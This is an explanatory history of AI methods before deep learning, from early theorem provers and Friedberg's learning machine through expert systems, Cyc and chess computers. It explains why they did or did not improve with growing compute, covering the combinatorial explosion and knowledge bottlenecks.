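# Which AI methods before deep learning failed to scale with compute, and why

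## What it means for an AI method to scale with compute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people need intelligence for, such as proving a theorem, playing chess or holding a conversation. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried several different methods. Some wrote explicit rules and had a program search through their consequences. Some bred designs and programs by random variation and selection, as in biological evolution. Others fitted adjustable models to data. These models included neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain. Since about 2012, deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers, has replaced the other approaches in most of the field.

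The price of computation fell for all of these methods alike. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) traces the cost of a standard unit of computing power across 150 years of machines. After inflation, it was about four million times cheaper by the early 2000s than in the 1970s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost kept falling after that, though more slowly from the mid-2010s. Rule-based programs could run on the new machines as well as neural networks could, and around 2000 several well-known writers expected this growth in computing power to bring evolutionary methods to human-level intelligence and beyond. It didn't, and few other methods turned the same growth into ability.

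### Compute and the scaling curve

Compute is the amount of calculation used for a task. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. A machine running at 10¹² FLOPS for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a machine ten times slower performs the same amount in ten days. A method that is easy to split across many machines finishes sooner but uses the same total compute.

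Learning systems use most of their compute in training. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Until 2010 it doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with hardware, though this trend rests on only 19 systems over 58 years. After 2010 it doubled about every six months because developers were buying more chips, not because chips had suddenly improved. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023. Every method could use cheap compute, but enormous quantities of it went to the methods that had already produced good results, and nobody has run most of the abandoned ones with anything like today's budgets.

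A scaling curve plots measured performance against compute, data or model size. The compute axis is normally logarithmic, with each step representing a tenfold increase. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) drew such curves for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, on a rating scale where a player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four. In three-day temperature forecasts, a tenfold increase reduced error by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In all five fields, compute had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly.

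A method scales usefully if each tenfold increase in compute still brings a worthwhile improvement, over the range of compute that people can afford. Diminishing returns of this kind are normal and should not count as a failure to scale.

The later programs on the chess curve had better algorithms as well as faster machines, so a line through different programs from different years can overstate what compute does for any one of them. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer could have matched the world champion. The overstatement is probably small here, because the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had expected 200 points for each tenfold gain in speed.

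### The competing methods

A symbolic system applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. Theorem provers and chess programs belong here, and so do expert systems, which answer specialist questions from rules that people have written down. The basic search runs like this:

1. Describe the starting situation and the goal.
2. List every move that the rules allow, and the situation to which each one leads.
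3. Stop if one of these situations meets the goal. Otherwise pick the most promising by some rule of thumb and go back to step 2.

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. It learns nothing from this search, so people have to supply its knowledge of chess, just as they supply a medical program's knowledge of medicine.

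An evolutionary algorithm varies candidate solutions at random and keeps the better ones, judged by a score called fitness. Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* gives the example of finding a formula that fits a set of data. The algorithm starts with 100 random formulas, each stored as a tree of symbols. Formulas with smaller total error have higher fitness. The algorithm draws 50 parents, with better odds for the fitter ones, and pairs them off. Each pair produces two children by swapping randomly chosen branches, and mutation then replaces one branch of each child with a new random one. The 50 parents and 50 children form the next generation, and the process repeats. Nearly all the compute goes to testing candidates, so the total is roughly the number of candidates tested times the compute per test.

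That example uses genetic programming (GP), in which the candidates are formulas or whole programs. *Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2008) outlines the same loop for programs in general: assemble random programs from a set of basic instructions, run each to measure its fitness, and breed the fitter ones. A genetic algorithm (GA) works on strings or vectors that encode a solution, often as ones and zeros. Mutation flips single bits, and recombination joins a segment of one parent to a segment of another.

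An evolution strategy (ES) works on vectors of real numbers and mutates them by adding normally distributed noise. It also selects differently. As *Resolving the Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) describes the two, genetic algorithms often choose parents by a lottery weighted by fitness or by small tournaments, while evolution strategies select deterministically. Modern versions go further and blend all the trials into a single update:

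θ ← θ + (η / nσ) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the current vector, ε₁ to εₙ are the n random directions, σ is the size of the perturbation, F is fitness, and η sets the step length. Directions with high fitness get a large weight in the sum, so θ tends to move in those directions.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by adjustable weights, and puts the sum through a fixed curve. The weights are the network's parameters, again θ, and a loss function L(θ) measures the error on a set of examples. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes that shows how the error changes with each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill, then does it again with fresh examples:

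θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Backpropagation makes this practical by computing the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. That pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forward, whether there are a thousand parameters or a billion. It yields one number for every parameter, whereas each trial of an evolution strategy on the same network yields only one number, the fitness. But backpropagation requires every stage between the parameters and the error to have a usable slope, so it can't be applied directly to a program tree or a set of rules.

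### Four ways to fail

The cost of compute fell more than a million-fold between the 1970s and the early 2000s. If a method's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a million-fold increase in compute cuts the error almost exactly in half (1,000,000^−0.05 ≈ 0.501), and the next million-fold increase halves it again. Neural language models follow curves of this general shape.

Now suppose each further step in a problem multiplies the possibilities by ten, as in the simplified chess that Thompson and colleagues use, where each turn offers ten moves. Looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six turns ahead takes 1,000,000. This exponential growth in possibilities as a problem gets longer or larger is called the combinatorial explosion. With b choices per step, a budget of C evaluations reaches a depth of log C / log b, so the million-fold increase adds six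 steps when b is 10 and three when b is 100. Whether that helps depends on the problem, since six more turns of lookahead greatly improve a chess program but six more steps are almost useless to a theorem prover that needs two hundred.

Performance can also level off early as compute increases. In evolutionary algorithms, the usual cause is premature convergence, in which the descendants of a few good candidates take over the population until recombination only shuffles near-copies. *A Review on Influx of Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2025) lists mutation and adaptive mutation rates among the remedies. If these fail, even a million times more compute will produce more near-copies instead of better candidates.

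Some systems were never limited by compute. An expert system with 500 rules gives the same answers on a machine a million times faster, only sooner. Its performance is capped roughly by either the compute or the rules, whichever allows less, so more compute doesn't help when the rules are the limit. Hand-written rules are the clearest example of such a bottleneck, but data and the fitness measure can be bottlenecks too. Eiben and Smith point out that fitness in nature is observed afterwards, from which organisms survived and reproduced, whereas an evolutionary algorithm needs a definition of it in advance. An engineer can define fitness for an antenna using signal strength, which is a number, but it is much less clear how anyone would define it for general intelligence.

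The remaining failure is harder to see because the method does improve with compute, but a rival improves faster, and the gap widens as the problems grow. Only a compute-matched comparison, which gives both methods the same compute, reveals this. Suppose the slower method's error falls as C^(−0.05) and its rival's as C^(−0.1). The million-fold increase in compute halves the first error and cuts the second to a quarter. The gap can also be measured by how many times more compute the slower method needs to match its rival's error. If the slower method's exponent is β and its rival's is α, with α the larger, this ratio grows as C^(1 − β/α), where C is the slower method's compute. In this example, the ratio grows as the square root of C, so a million times more compute makes it a thousand times larger.

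*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much compute two neural networks for text need to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one piece after another, was a standard choice before 2017, and the transformer later replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At 2017 compute levels the estimated factor is about 77, but this figure relies on extrapolation because the models tested had at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM did scale, since it kept improving with more compute, but it fell further behind the transformer.

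One method can fail in different ways on different tasks. An evolutionary algorithm searches a fitness landscape, where the height of each point is the fitness of one candidate. If the landscape is smooth, so that similar candidates have similar fitness, selection can climb toward fitter candidates. Eiben and Smith make this the condition for an evolutionary algorithm to improve over time. If flipping a single bit scrambles the fitness, the same algorithm can only guess. Guessing one correct string of n bits takes on the order of 2ⁿ trials, a combinatorial explosion, so the million-fold increase lets the algorithm find strings only about 20 bits longer.

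### Failure is relative to a task, a range and a rival

The claim that a method "failed to scale" has no definite meaning unless the task is specified. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, a result in the mathematics of search, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Eiben and Smith conclude that there is no universal best solver. They repeat a saying in their field that an evolutionary algorithm is the second-best solver for any problem, because a carefully built specialist method beats it but might take years to build. The theorem has limited relevance in practice, since most of the problems it averages over have no structure and the ones people care about usually do.

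Which method performs best can also depend on the compute budget, so a small trial may favor the wrong one. In one comparison that Eiben and Smith cite, on synthetic test problems, mathematical programming methods did better when the budget allowed few evaluations, and evolutionary algorithms overtook them when it allowed many. The same article cites a book, based on industrial experience, that places the niche of evolution strategies where evaluations are scarce. Both can be right about their own problems. Findings on LSTMs also differ. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites research that found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scales, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer ahead even at the small end of their experiments. The earlier research was on speech and theirs was on text, so the scale at which transformers overtake LSTMs, if there is one, probably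 depends on the task.

The measured growth in a method's efficiency depends on which rival it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues studied a series of increasingly large modern transformers of a type called mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the network is active at a time. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary transformers.

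Even a compute-matched comparison doesn't account for how much effort people have put into each method. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that exhaustive tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Researchers took years to work out how to scale transformers. Most older methods never got that much attention at large compute budgets, and their measured curves stop at about the point where people lost interest.

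## 1956–1973: early search programs and machine evolution meet exponential growth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organizers wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, a historical introduction from the Santa Fe Institute Press, recounts that the meeting produced no such advance. Over the next 17 years, some researchers wrote programs that searched through the consequences of rules, and a few tried to evolve programs. Both groups ran into exponential growth while their problems were still tiny.

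### How the first problem solvers searched

The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved theorems of elementary logic from five axioms and three rules of inference. It worked backwards, in a loop that Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), sets out roughly like this:

1. Take the next problem from a list, which at first holds only the theorem to prove.
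2. Look through the axioms and earlier theorems for one from which the problem would follow in a single step. If there is one, stop with a complete proof.
3. If a step would work only given some further statement, add that statement to the list as a new problem. Then go back to step 1.

Newell, Shaw and Simon added tests to the Logic Theorist that favored simple problems and threw out hopeless ones, but these hardly improved its overall efficiency. The logician Hao Wang then proved the same theorems exhaustively with far less computation. Minsky thought Wang's criticism missed the point, since Wang's method couldn't reuse earlier results and was sure to degrade on harder problems. The theorems were so small that brute force could beat clever search, which made them poor evidence about how either method would handle larger ones.

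Newell, Shaw and Simon next tried to separate the search method from the subject matter. Their General Problem Solver compared the current situation with the goal, picked one difference, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation didn't apply yet, making it apply became a new subgoal. People still had to supply the differences and operations for each subject.

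In 1965 J. Alan Robinson reduced logical proof to a single rule, resolution. The prover adds the negation of the theorem to the axioms, writes everything as clauses (statements joined by "or") and looks for a contradiction. From "A or B" and "not-A or C", it derives "B or C". Some chain of these steps reaches a contradiction if the theorem follows from the axioms, but otherwise the search may never end.

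Every new clause can combine with all the old ones. Suppose a prover starts with 20 clauses, one pair in ten can combine, and each round tries every untried pair. The pool grows to 39 clauses, then 94, 457, about 10,400 and, after the fifth round, more than five million. The first four rounds take about 100,000 pairings, the fifth brings the total to 54 million, and the sixth would bring it to about 15 trillion. If a computer were just fast enough to finish four rounds, one a million times faster could finish the fifth in the same time, but not the sixth. Real provers discard duplicates and redundant clauses, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

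Toy problems hid the difficulty because they had few steps and few options at each step. A plan for stacking blocks might need four steps with ten options at each, which gives 10,000 possible sequences. A task with ten steps and 100 options at each has 10²⁰ sequences, or 10¹⁶ times as many. A million-fold increase in compute provides only 10⁶ of that factor.

### The arithmetic of game search

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, a program that looks d moves ahead must evaluate 35^d positions. A million-fold speed-up therefore lets the program look log 1,000,000 / log 35 ≈ 3.9 moves further ahead.

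The program chooses its move by minimax. It scores the positions at the end of its search and works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest. Alpha–beta pruning gives the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of at least 3. It then examines move B and finds that the opponent's first reply limits it to a score of 1. Move B can't be worth more than 1, so the program can skip the other 34 replies. The method is named after the two bounds it updates during the search. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already limit it.

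The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. In the worst order it saves nothing. If the best move always comes first, the count falls from 35^d to about 2 × 35^(d/2) for even d:

| Moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

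Pruning halves the exponent, so the million-fold speed-up now lets a program search about 7.8 moves deeper, but the growth is still exponential. Minsky guessed that a program that merely counted pieces to evaluate positions would play a devastating game if it could search 20 levels deep. He estimated that the largest computers of 1961 could search roughly six levels. Going from six to 20 takes 4 × 10²¹ times as much compute without pruning, and 6 × 10¹⁰ times as much with ideal pruning. He estimated that searching to the end of the game would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices for chess and 10⁴⁰ for checkers, and he concluded that better hardware alone would not solve the field's problems.

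### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg spent the summer of 1957 at IBM trying to obtain programs without writing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) reported that an IBM 704 simulated a much simpler computer, which he named Herman, together with a "Teacher" and a "Learner". Herman ran programs of 64 instructions, and after each run the machine recorded only success or failure. The procedure Friedberg published in 1958 tried many programs and came to favor, for each location, the instruction most often associated with success. It used variation and selection, but it selected single instructions instead of whole programs.

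The tasks were tiny, such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and putting the result in an assigned location. The machine learned to solve such problems, but by Minsky's account it took about 1,000 times longer than drawing whole programs at random until one worked. Faster hardware would have sped up the random search just as much, leaving the ratio unchanged. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was dissatisfied with how the machine had succeeded. He said he was as near to his ultimate goal as the person who discovered that paper sticks to a comb was to radio.

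In a follow-up, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to fix the method by changing how the machine generated and scored instructions, and sometimes by starting it with useful ones. Performance improved but remained slightly worse than chance. The researchers concluded that scoring individual instructions can aid learning, because machines with the scoring mechanism did better than machines without it. Minsky disagreed. He argued that each improvement made the search take bigger random steps, so the machine's results approached chance because its behavior became more random. His explanation seems better, since effective feedback should beat random guessing. The team's real success came from splitting problems into parts and solving the parts in sequence, but that demonstration used no reinforcement.

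### Minsky's diagnosis

Minsky blamed the shape of the fitness landscape and the way the machine assigned credit. Changing one instruction in a program usually either leaves the result unchanged or changes it greatly. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. On really difficult problems, he thought, finding any significant peak at all was harder than avoiding getting stuck on a low one, which was what researchers worried about. On flat ground, small steps give a hill-climbing search no information about which way to go.

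Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of many choices led to a success. Suppose five of Friedberg's 64 instructions produce a success and the other 59 are harmless. The success then raises the standing of all 64. An instruction may help when placed next to one instruction and do damage next to another, so its average record shows little about its value. Minsky argued that credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, such as subroutines. A machine could divide credit evenly among a million decisions only if those decisions were nearly independent, and such a machine would be a weak problem solver.

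Arthur Samuel's checkers program showed a way around this. It scored a position with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the center. At each move it compared that score with the one it got by looking ahead, and used the difference to adjust the weights. It could therefore learn from every move, rather than only from the result of each game. Minsky called it the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability.

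Minsky proposed breaking problems into a hierarchy of subgoals, rewarding progress on each, and training on a graded sequence of tasks. He doubted that "incremental" or "statistical" learning should have a central place. Yet he also described a machine that jitters all its parameters at once and correlates each jitter with the change in the output, which is close to a modern evolution strategy. He saw the great advantage that its sampling effort grows only linearly with the number of parameters, but he set it aside because he expected most interesting problems to grow exponentially harder as variables were added. Minsky was right about Friedberg's programs, but he was too quick to extend that judgment to incremental learning in general, which is how today's neural networks learn.

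Evolutionary work continued on problems better suited to it. Friedberg's co-author Dunham returned to the idea in *Design by natural selection* (Dunham, Fridshal and Fridshal, 1963). In the decade's best-known project, published as *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966), Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. These machines are small tables that give an output and a next state for each input. A mutation added or deleted a state, or changed a single output or transition, and the better predictors survived. Because fitness counted correct predictions, a machine could be slightly better than its parent, which Friedberg's pass-or-fail test did not allow.

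A smooth score could still reward the wrong behavior. On a sequence that marked which whole numbers are prime, evolution converged on a one-state machine that always predicted "not prime", which is correct for 81% of the numbers up to 500. More compute would not have helped, because the simplest machine that scored well did nothing to identify primes.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. He spent two months on his survey. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed it with several replies.

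Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments. As a knowledge base grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows far faster. In theorem proving, this had rapidly cancelled out the advantages of faster computers. The programs that did work contained a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. Chess programs had reached the level of English county club players, and he mostly credited the people who had designed their evaluation functions. He was impressed by Terry Winograd's program, which conversed about blocks on an imaginary table, but it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about that tiny world. Lighthill concluded that general-purpose intelligence was as remote as ever, and reported a broad view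 that no general system would learn to handle a large knowledge base in the 20th century.

The report cost AI the confidence of much of the British academic establishment, including its funders, for almost a decade.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. He thought intelligence would be a dull subject if computers could achieve it by running huge searches. Researchers were studying heuristics, rules of thumb that cut a search down, and he argued that a good heuristic expressed a deep understanding of its subject, no matter who had supplied it. Lighthill doubted that heuristics could ever cope with large knowledge bases, which Sutherland called almost an act of faith because nobody could yet know.

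The computer scientist Roger Needham mostly sided with Lighthill, but he pointed to one general principle that researchers had found, a theorem of Hart, Nilsson and Raphael. Their search always extends the path with the lowest estimated total length, which is its length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete path the search selects is a shortest path. The theorem doesn't provide a method for making good estimates.

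John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organizers, insisted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the field had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he conceded that some people had been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving, and that the inventors of the General Problem Solver had published predictions that failed. He also corrected Lighthill on chess, saying experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered even more than the evaluation function.

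### Does exponential cost limit useful performance?

Later writers have generalized Lighthill's argument with complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They argue that if most tasks that need intelligence are exponentially hard, even a vastly better machine will solve only slightly larger problems. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument. The theorems usually concern solving every instance of a problem exactly, even in the worst case, and people rarely need all of that.

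The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and for 85,900 cities the number of tours has more than 386,000 digits. Yet Gwern cites an exact solution for an 85,900-city case. Solvers rule out huge sets of tours without listing them, much as alpha–beta pruning rules out replies. Near-optimal tours can be found for far larger cases, and by 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum.

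Constant-factor gains, such as faster chips or tighter code, help less against exponential growth. A thousandfold speedup lets an unpruned chess search look only about two moves further ahead. But a small edge can matter a great deal in competition. In Gwern's example, a chess engine with a 94% chance of winning each game against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Complexity still matters. A reader's comment on *Complexity no bar to AI* defends complexity as a decent guide to difficulty, particularly when it measures the average computation needed for an approximate answer. The travelling salesman methods work because distances on a map have structure that a solver can exploit. Friedberg's landscape had almost no such structure at the scale of a single instruction, and the computation needed to search it at that scale did grow exponentially.

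Lighthill's argument does show that faster computers would not make unguided search practical. But it does not show that there is a limit to how good the guidance can become, or that people must supply it. Samuel's program had already learned some of its own guidance, but in 1973 nearly all the guidance in search programs still came from people, who had to work it out and write it down for one subject at a time.

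## 1975–2005: expert systems, Cyc and the search programs that did scale

Lighthill had noticed in 1973 that the AI programs that worked contained a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Over the next decade, many researchers did this deliberately, trying to avoid the combinatorial explosion by writing down so much knowledge that a program would hardly need to search. Faster computers helped these knowledge systems very little. Meanwhile, other researchers kept building search programs for chess and logic problems, and those programs improved with almost every generation of hardware.

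### How an expert system reasons

One of the first expert systems in daily industrial use was R1, later renamed XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building it in December 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose the components of its VAX computers one by one, so nearly every order was unique. A typical system had about 90 components, and someone had to check that nothing was missing and decide where each part would go. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this job.

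McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, describes how XCON works. It has a working memory, which holds descriptions of the components and of the partly finished configuration, and a collection of if-then rules, grouped by subtask. It repeats the following loop:

1. Compare the conditions of every rule with the contents of working memory.
2. Choose one rule whose conditions all hold. If a general rule and a more specific one both qualify, choose the specific one.
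3. Carry out the rule's action, which changes working memory, and go back to step 1. When no rule for the current subtask applies, that subtask is finished.

One rule deals with a module that connects terminals to the computer. While placing modules, XCON starts checking for panel space if the next module is of this type and has no panel space yet, and if a suitable backplane (a board with slots) has enough free slots.

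A typical order took XCON about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. Of the 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, possible sequences, XCON followed only one. McDermott had expected the program to propose partial configurations, test them and reject the bad ones. He found that with enough knowledge at each step it never had to backtrack, so for this task the rules eliminated the combinatorial explosion. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

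Compute was a minor difficulty for XCON. In late 1979 it needed 2.5 minutes of processor time for an average order. By August 1980 it needed about 15 minutes, because orders had become more complex, XCON now processed incomplete orders twice, and DEC had moved it to a slower computer. McDermott expected a faster version of the software that runs the rules to cut this to about 1.5 minutes.

### Maintenance grew with the rules

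The first version of XCON had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. It could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. A rewrite cut the total to 500 by removing redundant rules, but corrections and new features raised it to 850 by the end of 1980.

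These rules were slow to collect because the experts could say what was missing only when they saw XCON make a mistake. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Wrong or missing rules caused roughly two-fifths of the reports. The rest were split about equally among errors in the component database, errors in the input, and reports filed when XCON had been right.

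DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain XCON. Polit, a DEC employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and by the mid-1980s it had 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Maintaining XCON didn't get easier. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite estimates that it had up to 6,000 rules, and a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed every year. If XCON had 6,000 rules and the same share of them changed, DEC's staff had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 a year, or about ten every working day, just to keep it from getting worse.

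Each change can also become harder as the collection grows, since a new rule may interfere with an old one. The number of pairs of rules rises from about 31,000 with 250 rules to 18 million with 6,000, though most pairs never interact because XCON considers only the rules for its current subtask. McDermott, writing when XCON had 850 rules, found that he could add large new features with almost no change to the existing rules. But DEC later had to develop special techniques to keep the program maintainable.

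Better notation helped. Wright and his colleagues built a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T, which stored facts about the products separately from the procedures that used them and checked new facts for contradictions. Preparing an order for the factory had taken 7 to 14 days by hand, and the system could do it at the push of a button. But some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and people still had to enter every change. Wright and his colleagues observed that developers had to schedule this work around changes in the products rather than their own plans.

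### AM and Eurisko run out of discoveries

Douglas Lenat's 1976 doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician), was an attempt to build a program that discovered its own knowledge instead of depending on people to write it. He gave AM 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with an estimated worth, and always did the one with the highest estimate next. The heuristics determined how it carried out a task and which new concepts and tasks it created. One heuristic was to look for a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched it run and gave the concepts their familiar names.

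AM stored the definition of each concept as a small program in the language Lisp, and it made new concepts partly by mutating these programs. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items are equal and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. If a mutation deletes the check on the first items, the program tests only whether both lists run out at the same time, which means they have the same length. That is a useful concept and a step toward the idea of number. If the mutation instead deletes the test on the rest of each list, the program checks only whether the lists start with the same item, which is much less interesting.

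Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM's amazingly simple methods seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. After its early successes, AM drifted back to elementary arithmetic and then ran out of tasks it rated as worthwhile. Lenat and Brown (1984) offered two explanations in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

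The first was a shortage of heuristics. About two dozen heuristics contributed to each discovery, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. With H heuristics and D discoveries, 24 × D ≈ 24 × H, so the number of discoveries was about equal to the number of heuristics. AM could not invent heuristics for the new fields it opened, so more computer time could not raise this limit. When Lenat added heuristics by hand, AM made a few more discoveries and stopped again.

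Their second explanation was that Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful mathematical function. This made the fitness landscape for mathematical concepts fairly smooth. When Lenat applied the same kinds of mutation to heuristics written in Lisp, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. Minsky had described the same problem with single instructions in Friedberg's machine.

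Lenat therefore designed a new language for AM's successor, Eurisko. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program explores heuristics as it would any other subject. It splits each heuristic into many small labeled parts, such as when it applies, what it does and how well it has worked, so that changing one part is more likely to leave a sensible heuristic. Lenat tried Eurisko in several fields. It became famous for designing fleets for a science-fiction war game, which exploited loopholes in the rules and won him a tournament twice in a row. But Eurisko, like AM, eventually stopped producing useful new ideas.

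It is hard to say how much AM really discovered. Lenat did not release the program, and critics complained that the published description was too vague for anyone to rebuild it. Lenat and Brown admitted that some apparently simple building blocks, such as the test for "not very often", contained a lot of heuristic knowledge. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behavior but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. The Lisp explanation is still persuasive, because the same mutations worked on one kind of program and failed on another. The one-to-one ratio between heuristics and discoveries is only a rough estimate from a single program.

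### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Lenat concluded that his programs had stopped producing new results because they contained too little knowledge about the world. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc to write down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what it had to contain. People eat only while they are awake. A person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc's staff entered such statements, called assertions, in a logical language, and the program drew conclusions from them. They planned to continue until Cyc had enough knowledge to read ordinary text and run its own experiments. It would then learn mostly on its own.

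In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. Cyc had about a million assertions by 1994. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million, and Lenat and his team had spent about 2,000 person-years on it. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the final size at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million. The labor up to 2017 was close to Lenat's higher estimate, but the team had entered many times more knowledge than he thought necessary, and Cyc had still not begun to learn on its own.

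The 2017 figures give an average of about 12,000 assertions per person-year, or 50 per working day. People did not enter assertions any faster between 1984 and 2017, even though computers became much faster. At that rate, a knowledge base ten times as large would need another 18,000 person-years.

Cyc found some commercial work. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it spotted a possible case of insider dealing because an organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc contained the fact that people who sit next to each other know each other. But for each new customer, staff still had to interview experts and go through the company's documents.

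Cyc's supporters had a serious case for this labor. Lenat argued that writers leave out the facts every reader already knows, so a program can't learn them from textbooks or encyclopedias. People would have to enter them once, and every later program could then build on them. An executive marketing Cyc told MIT Technology Review that each new application involved only a small learning curve. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Lenat's co-author Gary Marcus credits him with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, which would mean that the smaller attempts before Cyc had hardly tested the idea. Marcus has long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks.

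The argument about unwritten knowledge was reasonable in 1995, but language models later learned much common sense from text. Cyc's commercial record is weak evidence too, because ordinary expert systems and databases could do similar jobs. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it himself.

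Cyc's developers reported how much knowledge it contained but did not run it on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much its ability improved as it grew from one million assertions to 24 million. Nor can anyone rule out that it would have started to teach itself at 300 million, because entering that many by hand was too expensive.

### Belle and the value of looking further ahead

Chess programmers had an easier task, since the rules of chess fit on a page and never change. In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories developed Belle, a computer that could only play chess, with special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle examined 160,000 positions a second by 1980. *A short history of computer chess* puts the supercomputers of the time at about 5,000 positions a second.

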